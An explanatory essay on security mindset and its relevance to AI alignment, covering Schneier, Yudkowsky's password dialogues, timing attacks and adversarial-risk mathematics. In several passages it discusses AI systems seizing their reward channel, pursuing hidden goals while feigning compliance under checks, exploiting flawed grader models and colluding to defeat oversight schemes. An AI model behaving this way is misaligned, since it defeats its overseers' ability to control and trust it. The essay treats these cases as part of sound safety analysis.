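# Security mindset as a skill distinct from machine learning engineering

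## What security mindset means and why it entered AI alignment

Security mindset is the habit and skill of asking how a system could fail and which unchecked assumptions its safety depends on. The term comes from computer security, where practitioners use it for a way of thinking that some good programmers never learn. Some AI alignment researchers believe their field needs it too, and that people do not acquire it just by becoming skilled at building AI systems.

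AI alignment is the problem of building AI systems that try to do what people want them to do. Paul Christiano, who ran OpenAI's language model alignment team before moving to the Alignment Research Center, defined it in roughly those words in an interview with Daniel Filan (2021). By this definition, an assistant that misreads a request can still be aligned, while even a brilliant one is misaligned if it pursues some other end. Alignment researchers worry most about future systems so capable that nobody could correct their misalignment afterwards.

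### Two kinds of work

Machine learning engineering skill is the ability to build, train and improve models so that they score better on measured tasks. An engineer spends most days repeating a loop in which she picks data, trains a model on it (adjusting the model's internal numbers until its outputs fit the examples), tests it on examples it has not seen, and changes something to improve the score. If her spam filter catches 96 of every 100 junk messages, she might read through the misses, find that many are in Portuguese, add Portuguese examples, retrain, and get 97. The loop doesn't require her to think about the spammer, who is meanwhile rewording his messages until they get through.

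A security engineer starts by considering the adversary, such as a spammer. In *Computer Security and Privacy*, an introductory lecture at the University of Washington, Roesner (2020) summarises the mindset as challenging assumptions and thinking like an attacker. She asks students to identify four things in any technology: the assets worth protecting, the adversaries who might want them, the ways an adversary might get at them, and the risk, which depends on how much the assets matter and how likely an attack is. Security engineers then spend much of their time attacking existing systems, measuring how badly they break, and designing defences.

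This is a difference of emphasis, since machine learning researchers do study attackers. *Adversarial robustness*, the study of models under deliberately misleading inputs, is a busy research area. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), published by the research organisation FAR AI, says the field has received plenty of attention but made only modest progress.

### Schneier's essay

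Most writers on security mindset start from a short essay by the cryptographer Bruce Schneier, *The Security Mindset* (2008), which *Wired* had published five days earlier as *Inside the Twisted Mind of the Security Professional*. The essay opens with the ant farms that Uncle Milton Industries has sold to children since 1956. The box contains no ants, only a card to fill in so that the company can mail some. Schneier's friend was surprised that anyone could get ants by mail, but Schneier was interested that the company would "send a tube of live ants to anyone you tell them to."

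Schneier's other example is SmartWater, a liquid with an identifier linked to one owner. The owner paints it on his valuables so he can later prove they are his. When Schneier first heard of it, he thought a better idea would be to paint it on someone else's valuables and call the police.

In both cases the product does what its maker intended, for the customer its maker had in mind. Schneier claims that good engineering means thinking about how things can work, whereas "the security mindset involves thinking about how things can be made to fail." He thinks this doesn't come naturally to most people, including engineers. He blames its absence for poor security in voting machines, payment cards and medical devices, saying their designers were too busy getting them to work.

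Engineers objected in the comments under Schneier's essay. One replied that good engineering requires thinking about all sorts of failures, intentional or not. Another pointed out that a lazy engineer specifies the strongest bolt that fits, while a good one may choose a bolt that will snap before the expensive casting around it does. These objections are fair, and Schneier's contrast is too crude as it stands. Pat Cahalan, another commenter, refined it by suggesting that engineers mostly study *unintelligent* failures, such as a flood that softens the soil under a building, while security people study failures that somebody causes on purpose. Tadayoshi Kohno, who taught the course that Schneier's essay praises, made a similar distinction in *Computer Security and Privacy* (2008), assigning accidental failures to reliability, users' mistakes to usability, and intentional failures by intelligent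 parties to security. Cahalan also cautioned, in a point that enthusiasts tend to skip, that the flood is often far more likely than the saboteur, so in practice the engineer may be the better person to listen to.

### Average case and worst case

Machine learning engineers and security practitioners evaluate systems differently. *Average-case evaluation* judges a system by its typical performance on inputs from some distribution, a population of cases with its usual mix of common and rare ones. *Worst-case evaluation* judges it by its performance on the most damaging input anyone could find.

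In Schneier's essay, a student in Kohno's course wrote that she had collected her car from a dealership's service desk by giving the attendant only her last name. Over a year, thousands of customers might come to that desk, nearly all of them for their own cars, and the attendant would hand each of them the right keys in seconds. The procedure would score close to perfect on an average-case evaluation. But the attendant would also hand the keys to a thief who had learned a customer's last name, and would do so every time.

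Watching more ordinary customers would not reconcile the two grades of this procedure, because a thief deliberately picks an input that works instead of behaving like a randomly chosen customer. A clean record over the year may show only that no thief has tried. The dealership still may not need to change anything. Schneier wondered about its liability and insurance, and lax checks may be a sensible tradeoff, but nobody can judge that until someone notices the weakness.

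### The step to AI

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), did the most to bring the idea into AI alignment. In November 2017 he published two fictional conversations between a security professional and a philanthropist. The first, MIRI's *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia*, splits the skill into an easier part, imagining attacks and blocking them, and a harder part he calls deep security. *AI safety mindset*, an entry in Arbital, an online reference work on alignment, argues at greater length for applying the idea to AI.

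According to Arbital, a good-faith bridge design by competent engineers will probably stand up, but a new cipher by a competent programmer will probably break. Cryptographers therefore presume that every scheme, including their own next one, is flawed until it has survived sustained attack. Arbital gives several reasons for presuming the same of advanced AI designs. An AI that searches hard for the best way to satisfy its goal will find options its designers didn't foresee, much as a clever codebreaker does. Earlier proposals for making AI safe have mostly proved incomplete. And people have built many bridges but have never built a smarter-than-human system.

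The entry's main illustration is AIXI, a mathematical model of a general agent devised by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter. AIXI acts to maximise a number it receives through a reward channel. Hutter pictured its creators controlling that channel and using it to teach the agent to do what they liked. Nick Hay, a student of Hutter's, considered how this arrangement could be subverted and pointed out that AIXI could collect more reward by seizing the channel from its creators. AIXI's formal definition already implies this behaviour, so it would not be a malfunction.

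Arbital also concedes that the analogy with security is imperfect, because a cipher has enemies whatever its designer does, while an AI is an enemy only if its designers fail.

### Where the pressure comes from

Yudkowsky argues that failures don't require an enemy, because the search that leads to them matters more than any malice behind it. *Optimization pressure* is any process that searches for particular outcomes and so reaches states that chance would not. Random inputs might never trigger a rare fault in a program during the life of the universe, but a process that selects for the fault may still find it. Writers on AI have three sources of such pressure in mind, and they often switch between them without saying so.

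In the familiar case, outside attackers want a model to leak private data, approve a fraudulent payment or give instructions it should refuse. This case matches computer security almost exactly.

A flawed objective produces adversarial pressure even when no one intends harm. MIRI's *Ensuring smarter-than-human intelligence has a positive outcome* illustrates this with Mickey Mouse in *Fantasia*, who enchants a broom to fill a cauldron and cannot get it to stop. Arbital gives a subtler example. The AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber once suggested that an AI rewarded for improving its compression of sensory data would take up science and art, since both reveal patterns that make the world simpler to describe. Science and art would earn more reward than doing nothing, but the AI could earn far more by setting up a device that encrypts an endless stream of zeros and later reveals the key. The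 stream would look like incompressible noise until the key arrived, and then it would compress to almost nothing. The flaw in Schmidhuber's objective would matter only if an AI searched hard enough to find this trick.

The remaining source is a model that works against its developers. A commenter on the Arbital entry distinguished this from a flawed objective, where developers optimise for X and regret getting it. Here they optimise for X and get a system that pursues a different goal, Y. A reply cited evolution, which selected for reproduction and produced people who need technical training even to understand what it selected for. A capable system pursuing Y might also pretend to pursue X while its developers were checking. The first commenter accepted that training could go wrong in this way but doubted that the problem resembles computer security as closely as the entry implies, a doubt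 that recurs in much of the later dispute.

All three pressures can act on the same weak point. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* observes that most alignment schemes rely on helper models, which help train or check a main model. Suppose a helper scores the main model's answers and sometimes gives high marks to nonsense. An outsider can craft nonsense that gets past the helper. Training can push the main model towards nonsense that scores well, without anyone intending it. A main model with aims of its own could exploit the helper knowingly. In any of these cases, a helper that is right on 99 out of 100 typical answers may be no protection, though the damage depends on how hard the search for such errors is and on what other safeguards are in place.

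### Ability and disposition

Schneier's essay uses "security mindset" to mean both a disposition to think like an attacker unprompted and an ability to do so when asked. He illustrates the disposition with security professionals, who cannot enter a shop without noticing how they might steal from it and "can't help it." Near the end, he describes the ability, writing that anyone can exercise the mindset simply by trying to look at the world as an attacker would. He also suspects that the mindset is much harder to teach than cryptography or safecracking, which is more plausible for the disposition than for the ability.

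*Security Mindset*, a reference page by abramdemski on the forum LessWrong, calls the mindset a predisposition. *The security mindset* (Schoenmakers, Greene and colleagues, 2023) found no common definition in use and reports interviews with 21 cybersecurity professionals who strongly identified as having the mindset. Among other things, the interviewees described constantly monitoring for things that look slightly off. Some said the mindset had strained their mental health, caused tension at work or damaged personal relationships, which suggests that it is probably not a skill they can simply switch off. Because the interviewees were chosen for identifying with the mindset, the study shows what it is like to have it but provides little evidence about how common it is or how well it works.

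The two do not always occur together. Yudkowsky describes programmers who look for holes in their own cipher without prompting, others who wait until someone asks, and people for whom asking does not help. In his example of the last kind, the inventor of a hopeless cipher is pressed to say what could go wrong and replies that a user who loses the password will never recover the data, because the encryption is too strong. Emmett Shear, a programmer who commented under Schneier's essay, could build things or think about breaking them, but trying to do both on the same day gave him a headache.

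A test of an AI model can measure ability or disposition, depending on how the researcher sets the task. Asking a model to find the vulnerabilities in some code tests its ability. To test disposition, at least in part, a researcher can ask for a working login page without mentioning security and then check whether the page is safe. A model could do well on one test and badly on the other.

### Three separate claims

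The argument that alignment needs people, or machines, with security mindset bundles together three claims. Each could be true while the others are false.

1. Alignment needs this skill.
2. The skill is separable from engineering, meaning that a person's or model's level in one does not predict the level in the other well.
3. AI systems may gain it later than they gain engineering ability.

How much alignment needs security mindset depends on the problem itself, not on how rare the skill is among engineers. If well-trained models behave in new situations much as they did in testing, typical performance will be a decent guide, and the thief at the dealership will be a poor analogy.

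Yudkowsky's second dialogue, MIRI's *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*, describes security mindset as "a distinct cognitive talent" from general intelligence and from programming ability. The security professional who makes this claim argues that the internet would otherwise be far more secure. Her evidence is thin, because capable people with no time or no reason to look for holes would also produce insecure software. She also says that companies fix the bugs that show up in testing and ship because they are behind schedule, which she grants is sometimes the right decision.

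The claim about timing concerns how AI systems learn, so evidence about people does not settle it. Human engineers might be good at security too, because curious people study both, while models still learn engineering first because tasks with measurable scores are easy to train on. Models might instead become strong attackers early, since an attack on software either works or fails, which gives a clean training signal. Judging whether a novel design rests on a false assumption gives no such signal, or gives it years later, so a model could be excellent at breaking software and still be a poor judge of an alignment proposal.

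## The parts of the skill

Yudkowsky's *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia*, published by MIRI, uses passwords to explain the difference between ordinary paranoia and deep security. Coral, a security professional, and Amber, a philanthropist, discuss how a computer should check a user's password. Amber keeps adding obstacles for a thief, and Coral keeps asking what would have to be true for the obstacles to work.

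### From a hidden file to a hash

The simplest way to check logins is to keep a file of usernames and passwords. Anyone who reads the file can then log in as anybody. A programmer with ordinary paranoia pictures that thief and moves the file to a specially protected part of the disk. This bothers Coral because the programmer now has to assume that nobody can read the file. The special-purpose code that protects it runs less often than the rest of the system, so it may hide more bugs, and there may be a way to get data off the disk without running that code.

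Amber suggests encrypting the file. But the computer has to decrypt it to check a password, so it must keep the key somewhere, and a thief who can steal the file may be able to steal the key. Amber answers that stealing two things is harder than stealing one, especially if each is protected by its own code. Coral asks why she would stop there. She could also encrypt the key, hide the key to that key somewhere else, and continue until the computer has seven keys in seven places. Amber feels this is silly but can't say why.

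Protecting an encrypted file with seven keys hidden on the same disk is silly because the thefts are not independent. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a thief has a one-in-ten chance of stealing any given key. If the thefts were independent, he would steal all seven once in ten million tries. But a thief who has already read the encrypted file and one key has probably found a way to bypass the filesystem, the software that controls access to files, and read the disk directly. He can then read the other six keys with little extra effort. If his chance of finding such a bypass is one in fifty, his overall chance is at least one in fifty however many keys there are. Extra keys could even help him, because each hiding place needs its own code, which may contain a bug that lets him read the disk.

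Coral's solution is to store only a *one-way hash* of each password, not the password itself. A one-way hash turns any text into a string of characters and is easy to compute but impractical to reverse. At each login, the computer hashes what the user typed and checks whether the result matches the stored hash. A thief who copies the file can't log in by typing a stolen hash, because the computer would hash it again and get a different result.

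| Design | What the computer stores | What the designer has to assume |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden file | The passwords | Nobody can read that part of the disk |
| Encrypted file, hidden key | Scrambled passwords and a key | Nobody can get both, or trick the computer into decrypting |
| Seven hidden keys | Scrambled passwords and seven keys | Nobody can read the disk directly, or trick the computer into decrypting |
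| One-way hash | Hashes of the passwords | Nobody can run the hash backwards |

In the first three designs, the computer must be able to produce the password to check a login, so an attacker only has to make it perform this normal step at the wrong time. A computer that stores hashes never has to produce the password, so its designer doesn't have to argue about whether anyone might read the file.

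Yudkowsky calls this step deep security, which means redesigning a system so that its safety rests on fewer assumptions. But using a hash instead of the hidden file really swaps one assumption for another. The swap is a good one because cryptographers can attack a published hash function for years, while perhaps one programmer has ever examined the filesystem code closely. Coral grants that the number of assumptions isn't all that matters, since "it's better to use two true assumptions than one false assumption."

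Hashing alone does not keep passwords safe. A user may still choose "password" as a password, and a malicious program may read a password from memory just after the user types it. Coral would still keep the password file hidden, in case the hash function turns out to be broken. She would also add a *salt*, a random string that the computer attaches to each password before hashing. In Arbital's example, a user picks "rainbow" and the computer stores the salt "Q4bL" with the hash of "Q4bLrainbow", so a thief who has hashed all the common passwords in advance will not find a match.

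Amber reasonably asks whether adding defences works after all, since a hash is better than a second key and a salted hash is better still. Coral answers that the extra layers back up a main defence that she expects to hold without them. If someone instead applied twenty amateur ciphers in a row, on the theory that they couldn't all be breakable, she thinks an intern at the National Security Agency could get through them in an afternoon.

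Amber also suspects that deep security is just a higher grade of cleverness, and Coral responds with another pair of examples. Many websites require a capital letter, a digit and a punctuation mark, which turns "rainbow" into "rA1nbow!" and rejects the much stronger "correct horse battery staple". A better check measures how hard a password is to guess. Coral believes the people who came up with these two checks were thinking in different ways, though she calls this a guess. Yudkowsky's only evidence for two distinct skills comes from examples like these. Hashing passwords is now standard practice, so a programmer who does it may be following a textbook. Only a problem with no standard answer would show whether someone has the deeper skill.

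### Writing the safety argument down

Coral thinks a system's security rests on a story about why the system is safe. More formally, this story is a safety argument, a chain of factual claims from which the system's safety should follow. When Amber asks how anyone could train for deep security, Coral suggests writing the story down, checking whether it includes every factual assumption, and then asking whether one actually believes each one. She calls this a "screwy piece of advice that's probably not going to work."

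The exercise is harder than it sounds. Amber's first attempt is that the login system works to keep out attackers, which merely restates what she wants. Her next attempts are that passwords are "too hard" to guess or have "enough" randomness, and Coral rejects those words because they also depend on what the designer hopes for. Coral was after a pair of claims like these:

- Every password has at least 50 bits of entropy. That makes it as hard to guess as a random pick from 2<sup>50</sup> possibilities, or about 1.1 quadrillion.
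- No attacker can make more than a trillion guesses in total.

If both are true, an attacker's chance of guessing a password is less than one in a thousand. The claim about the number of guesses still needs support, so Coral breaks it into smaller ones. The system rejects guesses that come less than a second apart, the attacker gives up within a month, and he opens fewer than 300,000 connections at once. A month has about 2.6 million seconds, so he gets roughly 780 billion guesses, which is under the trillion.

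These claims are written specifically enough that they can be shown to be wrong. All three supporting claims concern an attacker at the login page. A thief who has copied the file of hashes can test guesses on his own machines without waiting a second between them. Arbital mentions attackers using thousands of graphics chips this way. If a thousand chips each tested a billion guesses a second, the trillion would take one second and the whole range of 2<sup>50</sup> about 19 minutes. The limit on guesses therefore depends on an unstated assumption that nobody reads the file, which the hash was supposed to make unnecessary. A designer who noticed this could choose a deliberately slow hash function or require longer passwords.

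Arbital has a more elaborate example of a missing claim. A builder writes a program that performs a dangerous action only if it receives the right password, and otherwise replies "Nope". He proves mathematically that it never outputs anything except "Yep" or "Nope" and never acts without the password. He inspects the chip under a microscope, puts the machine in a fortress behind a door with 12 keys, and assigns 24-hour bodyguards to the one person who knows the password. A cryptographer tells him that it will probably still be easy to extract the password over the network.

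The program compares a guess with the true password one character at a time and stops at the first mismatch, so a guess with the right first letter takes slightly longer to fail. The attacker tries each possible first letter many times, keeps the one that takes longest on average, and moves on to the next letter. A password of 20 lower-case letters has about 2 × 10<sup>28</sup> possibilities. Guessing letter by letter means testing 26 options for each of the 20 letters, or 520 in all, though each must be tried many times to distinguish the timing difference from network delays. The builder's proof about the content of the replies was correct, but to show that the program was safe he had to consider everything an outsider could observe, including the timing. Arbital cites a real attack of this kind that researchers demonstrated in 2003 against web servers using encrypted connections.

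Yudkowsky's concern here is AI. He wants to replace statements like "I believe my AGI won't want to kill anyone" with claims about what a training process can produce. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means an AI with abilities as broad as a person's.) One such claim might be that training on a certain objective only ever yields networks with a certain property, and that no network with that property would work out how to kill its programmers. He admits that this is still too coarse, and he leaves the property unspecified. Finding a property that anybody could check is most of the problem. Passwords are easier to reason about because a designer can count guesses.

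### Failures that look harmless

Companies often send automated email that they don't want answered, such as flight delay notices. Many used to put an invented return address at donotreply.com on these messages. Then someone registered the domain and began receiving everything sent there. According to a post on the blog Freedom to Tinker, which Yudkowsky and Arbital both quote, this included bounced messages with the original text attached. Some contained bank account statements, and others had information about military bases in Iraq.

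The senders must have known that they didn't own the domain, so they presumably thought that losing a few replies was harmless. They could have avoided the trouble by working out in advance what kinds of mail might end up there. They could also have decided that it was a bad idea to let any mail go to an address they didn't control, and used their own. The blog post recommends the second approach, because it protects people who don't think of the bounced bank statements.

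Coral uses the case to distinguish the two parts of the skill again. An ordinary paranoid asks how likely an attacker is to register donotreply.com, decides it is unlikely, and turns to something more urgent. Someone skilled in deep security learns that the belief that replies go nowhere was false. That is alarming however unlikely this attack is, because other parts of the design may rest on the same belief.

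The developers of OpenBSD, an operating system built for security, apply this reasoning to crashes. They treat any bug that might crash the system as a critical security hole, even if nobody has shown how to steal data with it. A crash means that some code doesn't behave as its programmers thought, so they can't say what else it might do. The classic example is the *buffer overflow*, in which a program sets aside a fixed amount of memory for an input but doesn't check the input's length. An overlong input then spills into neighbouring memory, which may include the address of the code that the program will run next. Random characters there will usually crash the program, but an attacker who chooses them carefully can use the same bug to send the program to code that does what he wants.

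Fixing every such failure takes time, and Arbital accepts that this would be a poor use of resources for a word processor that nobody relies on for anything critical. The rule suits software that has to work the first time. NASA faces no intelligent adversary, but according to Arbital, its engineers would not accept a space probe whose software crashed if the planets lined up perfectly, even if that would not happen for a very long time. A commenter on the entry observed that recommending the security mindset usually involves claiming that the extra work costs less than the attacks it prevents. This seems right, and it means that somebody has to judge the stakes before adopting the rule, even though the rule is attractive because it needs so little judgement afterwards.

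Yudkowsky once applied the rule to AI in an argument about a system that improves itself while its operators sleep. He wanted to measure its rate of improvement, but the other person thought an AI was unlikely to gain power so quickly. Yudkowsky replied that nobody should have to guess the speed. The system could suspend itself after a set amount of improvement and wait for a programmer to check it, which would work whether the improvement took a month or a millisecond. For the same reason, he would rather have operators approve each new method before the system uses it than rely on them to forbid a dangerous one in time. This design still assumes that the measurement is right and the suspension takes hold. He concedes that something else might break, but prefers that problem to a system that does harm while working as intended.

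### Habits from cryptography

Arbital's list of habits for AI safety overlaps with Coral's advice but focuses more on how people fool themselves. The first habit is to take the attacker's point of view and keep it. Fast XOR, the hopeless cipher whose inventor worries only about lost passwords, combines the data with a short password repeated over and over, and a codebreaker can easily exploit the repetition. The inventor does picture an adversary, but one who looks at the scrambled data and gives up. Arbital describes a similar lapse among people who propose to control powerful AIs by setting them against one another. Unless prompted, these people don't seem to look for ways the AIs could cooperate to defeat the scheme.

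Even an expert can make this mistake with his own work. Philip Zimmermann, who invented the encryption program PGP, recalled devising a cipher in college in the early 1970s that he thought no government could crack. Years later he found it in introductory textbooks, as a homework exercise in simple codebreaking. Designers may avoid thoughts that would expose fatal flaws in their designs, so Arbital advises them to submit safety schemes to outside experts. Coral considers this practice ordinary paranoia, since many programmers already do it. She adds that it matters most for people who can't attack their own ideas even when asked.

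The presumption that one's next scheme will fail has a logical side as well. Arbital borrows a distinction from mathematical logic to explain why a cipher is harder to get right than a bridge. The bridge engineer needs to find some design that stands up, and the cryptographer needs a design that survives every attack:

$$\exists d\;\; \text{Stands}(d) \qquad\qquad \exists d\;\forall a\;\; \text{Survives}(d,a)$$

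Here $d$ ranges over designs and $a$ over attacks that an opponent could think of. The extra "for all" makes a good design harder to find and harder to recognise, because a cipher that has survived a thousand attacks may fail against the next one. Arbital offers this as a metaphor, and it understates the demands on bridges a little, since a bridge also has to survive every wind and load. But engineers can list the loads and build in a margin for the worst of them, whereas nobody has a list of the attacks.

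Cryptographers respond by *reaching for formalism*, in Arbital's phrase. They prefer schemes simple enough to reason about mathematically, because they have found that complicated ones are usually weaker. For example, the Enigma machine, which Germany used in the Second World War, scrambled each letter by passing it through three rotating wheels. In 1926 its makers added a reflector that sent the letter back through the wheels to be scrambled three more times. As a side effect, no letter could turn into itself. A codebreaker who suspected that a message contained a certain phrase could slide the phrase along the scrambled text and rule out any position where the two had the same letter in the same place. For a 20-letter phrase, this eliminates slightly more than half of the wrong positions.

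Arbital also recommends formalism because it settles arguments. When Nick Hay pointed out that the AIXI agent would seize its own reward channel, the design was precise enough that nobody could claim its author had meant something else. But formalism doesn't guarantee security. The builder in the fortress had a valid proof and still lost his password because the proof didn't account for timing.

Another habit is checking whose judgement to trust. Anyone can design a system that they can't break themselves, so Schneier's test for a security expert is to ask what systems they have broken. Arbital suggests asking people who claim expertise in AI safety for their record of finding flaws in proposals, preferably flaws they could demonstrate rather than just argue for. MIRI used a version of this with new researchers, asking each to write a simple program that would do something useful, or else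 destroy the world, if it ran on a *hypercomputer*, an imaginary machine with unlimited computing power. Senior researchers then argued about what the program would really do. The exercise trains people to see what a design does instead of what its author intended, and it needs only a whiteboard. Its weakness as a test of skill is that the people who set it and the people who judge it belong to the same school of thought.

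The last item on the list has no strong counterpart in computer security. Arbital holds that AI developers should never plan on outwitting an AI much smarter than they are, because they don't have to build an enemy. Its *Omni Test* checks whether an AI would harm people if it knew everything and could do anything. If it would, its designers are relying on its weakness to keep people safe, much as people who used donotreply.com addresses relied on nobody registering the domain.

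### What practitioners report

Yudkowsky and Arbital describe what they think a good security thinker does. Schoenmakers and colleagues, who interviewed 21 cybersecurity professionals, asked people in the trade. From the interviews they drew three connected activities:

- *Monitoring* is staying alert for anything that might be a security anomaly.
- *Investigating* is looking more deeply into an anomaly to find out whether it reveals a flaw.
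- *Evaluating* is judging how much the flaw matters in its wider context.

According to the study, the three parts develop differently and have different effects on people's lives and work, which suggests that someone could be strong in one and weak in another. For example, a security guard might notice every odd thing on a camera feed without knowing what any of it implies.

The activities fit the habits above fairly well. The OpenBSD developers' attitude to crashes resembles monitoring, with a strict rule about what counts as an anomaly. The cryptographer who asks how long the machine takes to say "Nope" is investigating. Evaluating fits less comfortably, since the rule about harmless failures is to fix a flaw without first working out whether it matters. That rule makes sense for a designer who can still change the system easily, but a company's security team with 400 open flaws and a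 week to work on them has to rank them. The larger gap is that all three activities concern finding and judging flaws in something that exists, and none of them obviously includes the move from a hidden file to a hash, where the designer changes the system so that the question no longer arises.

*Security Mindset Fundamentals and Second Language Learning*, which proposes introducing the subject in school language lessons, divides the skill differently, into situational awareness and analytical, creative and practical adversarial thinking. *Fostering a cyber security mindset* (2017) uses the term for something much more modest: ordinary computer users keeping security in mind in their everyday choices, which doesn't require the ability to find flaws.

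The security mindset has many definitions, and critics within the security field argue that there is little evidence for a single attitude that lets people think like attackers. They would replace it with several attitudes, each tied to a role in designing, building and running a system. On this view, the person who picks a simple architecture needs a different outlook from the person who tries to break the finished product, and a course that promised to teach both of them "the security mindset" would be vague about its content. The proposal comes from education, where its advocates use it to plan courses, and their case for it also rests largely on conceptual argument.

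The accounts have more in common than you would expect from their labels. All but the one about ordinary users involve actively looking for ways a system could go wrong, and nearly all treat the skill as having several components. Even Yudkowsky, who uses one name for the whole skill, thinks that many people have the easier part without the harder one. It is still disputed whether a person who is good at one component tends to be good at the rest.

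The interviews can't settle that. Interviewees had to identify with a description taken from earlier literature, so some agreement with that literature was guaranteed. There was also no comparison group. Good programmers without the mindset might describe monitoring, investigating and evaluating bugs in much the same words, and professionals who find many flaws might not recognise themselves in the description. A better test would give a mixed group of people separate tasks, such as spotting an anomaly, breaking a design, ranking flaws and simplifying a system's safety argument. If people who did well on one task also tended to do well on the others, by more than general ability could explain, there would be some reason to speak of one mindset. If not, employers would have to decide which of these abilities they needed.

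## Why rare failures matter once something searches for them

A security professional who spends a day fixing a crash that no user has ever seen may be wasting her time, depending on whether inputs reach the system more or less at random or something is choosing them. The mathematics behind this is mostly ordinary probability.

### Counting inputs

In MIRI's dialogue about passwords, Coral asks Amber to imagine a program that takes one kilobyte of input at a time. A kilobyte is 8,000 bits, so there are 2<sup>8000</sup> possible inputs, or roughly 10<sup>2400</sup>. Coral supposes that 10<sup>100</sup> of these make the program do something its designer didn't intend. That is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, but only one input in 10<sup>2300</sup>.

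She also supposes that the computer gets a billion inputs a second. A computer running since the Big Bang, about 4 × 10<sup>17</sup> seconds ago, would have processed about 4 × 10<sup>26</sup> inputs by now. If they were random, the chance that even one was bad would be about one in 10<sup>2273</sup>.

An attacker can search for a failure instead of picking inputs at random. Odds of one in 10<sup>2300</sup> are about the odds of randomly guessing 955 specific bytes out of the 1,000. Suppose the program leaks whether each byte is correct, like the one that took slightly longer to reject a password with the right first letter. A byte has 256 possible values, so the attacker needs at most 955 × 256 tries, or about 244,000. At a billion inputs a second, that takes a quarter of a millisecond.

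Without leaked information about a long random password, an attacker can only guess, which is why such a password is safe. A designer therefore needs to know whether anything an attacker can observe, or read in the code, would help him find the inputs that cause failures. She learns little from counting those inputs.

### Standard risk and adversarial risk

Machine learning researchers write the difference between typical and worst-case performance as two formulas. *Standard risk* is a model's average loss on ordinary cases:

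$$R_{\text{std}}(f)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\big[\,\text{loss}(f(x),\,y)\,\big]$$

Here $f$ is the model, $x$ is an input such as a photograph, and $y$ is the correct answer. The loss measures how bad the model's answer $f(x)$ is. In the simplest version, it is 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one. $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over $D$, the distribution that cases come from. With the simplest loss, standard risk is the error rate.

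*Adversarial risk* lets somebody tamper with each input before the model sees it:

$$R_{\text{adv}}(f)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\max_{d\in\Delta}\,\text{loss}(f(x+d),\,y)\Big]$$

The new symbols are $d$, a change to the input, and $\Delta$, the set of changes the adversary may make. The $\max$ selects the allowed change that does the most damage. An *adversarial example* is an input that someone has altered slightly to make the model get it wrong. In Mądry and Kolter's tutorial slides, *Adversarial Robustness*, a classifier labels a photograph as a pig with 91 percent confidence. After a faint pattern is added, it labels the photograph as an airliner with 99 percent confidence.

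The photographs are still drawn at random, but because the $\max$ is inside the average, the adversary looks at each one and chooses a change to suit it. If the $\max$ were outside, the adversary would have to find one change that worked on the whole collection, which is harder.

Adversarial risk can be much higher than standard risk. Suppose a spam filter catches 97 of every 100 junk messages, so its standard risk on junk mail is 0.03. A spammer can replace one word in each message, in 1,000 possible ways. For 60 of the 97 caught messages, exactly one of those changes gets the message through, and for the other 37, none does. If he made changes at random, and the three messages that already got through still did, the filter would miss about 3.06 messages in 100. If he searched for the change that works, it would miss 63, so its adversarial risk is 0.63. *Adversarial robustness for latent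 models* (2021) calls the difference between the two risks, here 0.60, the *boundary risk*. It is never negative, because the adversary can always leave an input unchanged.

Adversarial risk measures the worst case only within $\Delta$, the set of changes the researcher allows, and attackers can go outside that set. Mądry and Kolter focus on tiny changes to pixels and openly set aside which changes to allow, though they note that merely rotating and shifting a picture could fool the best vision models of the time. Researchers also disagree on how to define adversarial risk. According to *The Many Faces of Adversarial Risk* (2022), the definitions differ in which adversaries they consider and how large a change those adversaries can make.

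A stricter measure would be the largest loss on any input that could occur. Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, call this worst-case risk and explain that nobody computes it because that would require searching every possible input and knowing the right answer for each. Testing only small changes to a photograph whose correct label is known avoids the second problem, since a slightly altered photograph of a pig still shows a pig.

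### Why a directed change beats a random one

*Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019) includes a calculation that shows where the adversary's advantage comes from. It uses a linear model, which classifies images by which side of a flat boundary they fall on. Suppose a small colour image consists of 3,072 numbers, and someone adds random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to each one. The noise moves the image a total distance of about 5.54, but suppose it pushes the image across the boundary only 1 percent of the time.

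That 1 percent error rate determines the distance to the boundary. The noise is spread over 3,072 directions, and only the part that points straight at the boundary counts. In that direction, the noise typically moves the image by about 0.1. A value drawn from a bell curve is more than 2.33 standard deviations above the average 1 percent of the time, so the boundary must be about 0.23 away. Someone who knows the right direction can cross it with a change of just over 0.23, about a twenty-fourth of the length of the noise. Random changes of length 1 would be more than four times as long as the directed one, but fewer than one in 10<sup>37</sup> would cross the boundary.

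Neural networks aren't linear, but for most of the test images in the paper the nearest error lay about where the linear formula predicted.

Anyone with access to the model's internals can easily find this direction. Engineers train a model by calculating how to adjust its parameters to reduce the loss. Mądry and Kolter point out that the same method can be used to adjust the input to raise the loss. Engineers therefore already use the attacker's main tool every day, for a different purpose. Mądry and Kolter end their slides by saying that the field needs "more of a worst-case mindset".

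### What a million clean tests show

Suppose a company tests a system on a million inputs drawn at random from ordinary use and sees no failures. If the true failure rate is $p$ and the tests are independent, the chance of $n$ clean tests in a row is $(1-p)^n$. To bound $p$, a statistician asks which rate would make such a run only 5 percent likely:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad p = 1-0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

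After $n$ trials without a failure, one can be 95 percent confident that the failure rate is at most about $3/n$. This approximation, called the *rule of three*, holds because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very nearly −3. For a million tests, the bound is 3 in a million. A system that fails at that rate would fail about 3,000 times in a billion uses, so a system could pass a million tests without a failure and still fail thousands of times after release.

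Medical researchers face the same problem with far smaller numbers. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies from the bench*, derive the exact formula and apply it to a cancer drug that permanently damages hearing in up to 31 percent of patients. If seven patients receive an added protective treatment and none loses any hearing, the researchers can be 90 percent confident that the rate is now below 31 percent. Carter and Woolson warn that a small trial showing no harm does not prove a treatment harmless.

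The rule gives only a ceiling on the failure rate, and the company's system may have no failures at all. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a guide to drug safety, notes that the rule can make an unobserved side effect look more common than it is. The company would need three billion clean tests to lower the ceiling to one in a billion. Lowering it to the true rate for Coral's program would take 3 × 10<sup>2300</sup> tests, so random testing could never distinguish her program from a flawless one.

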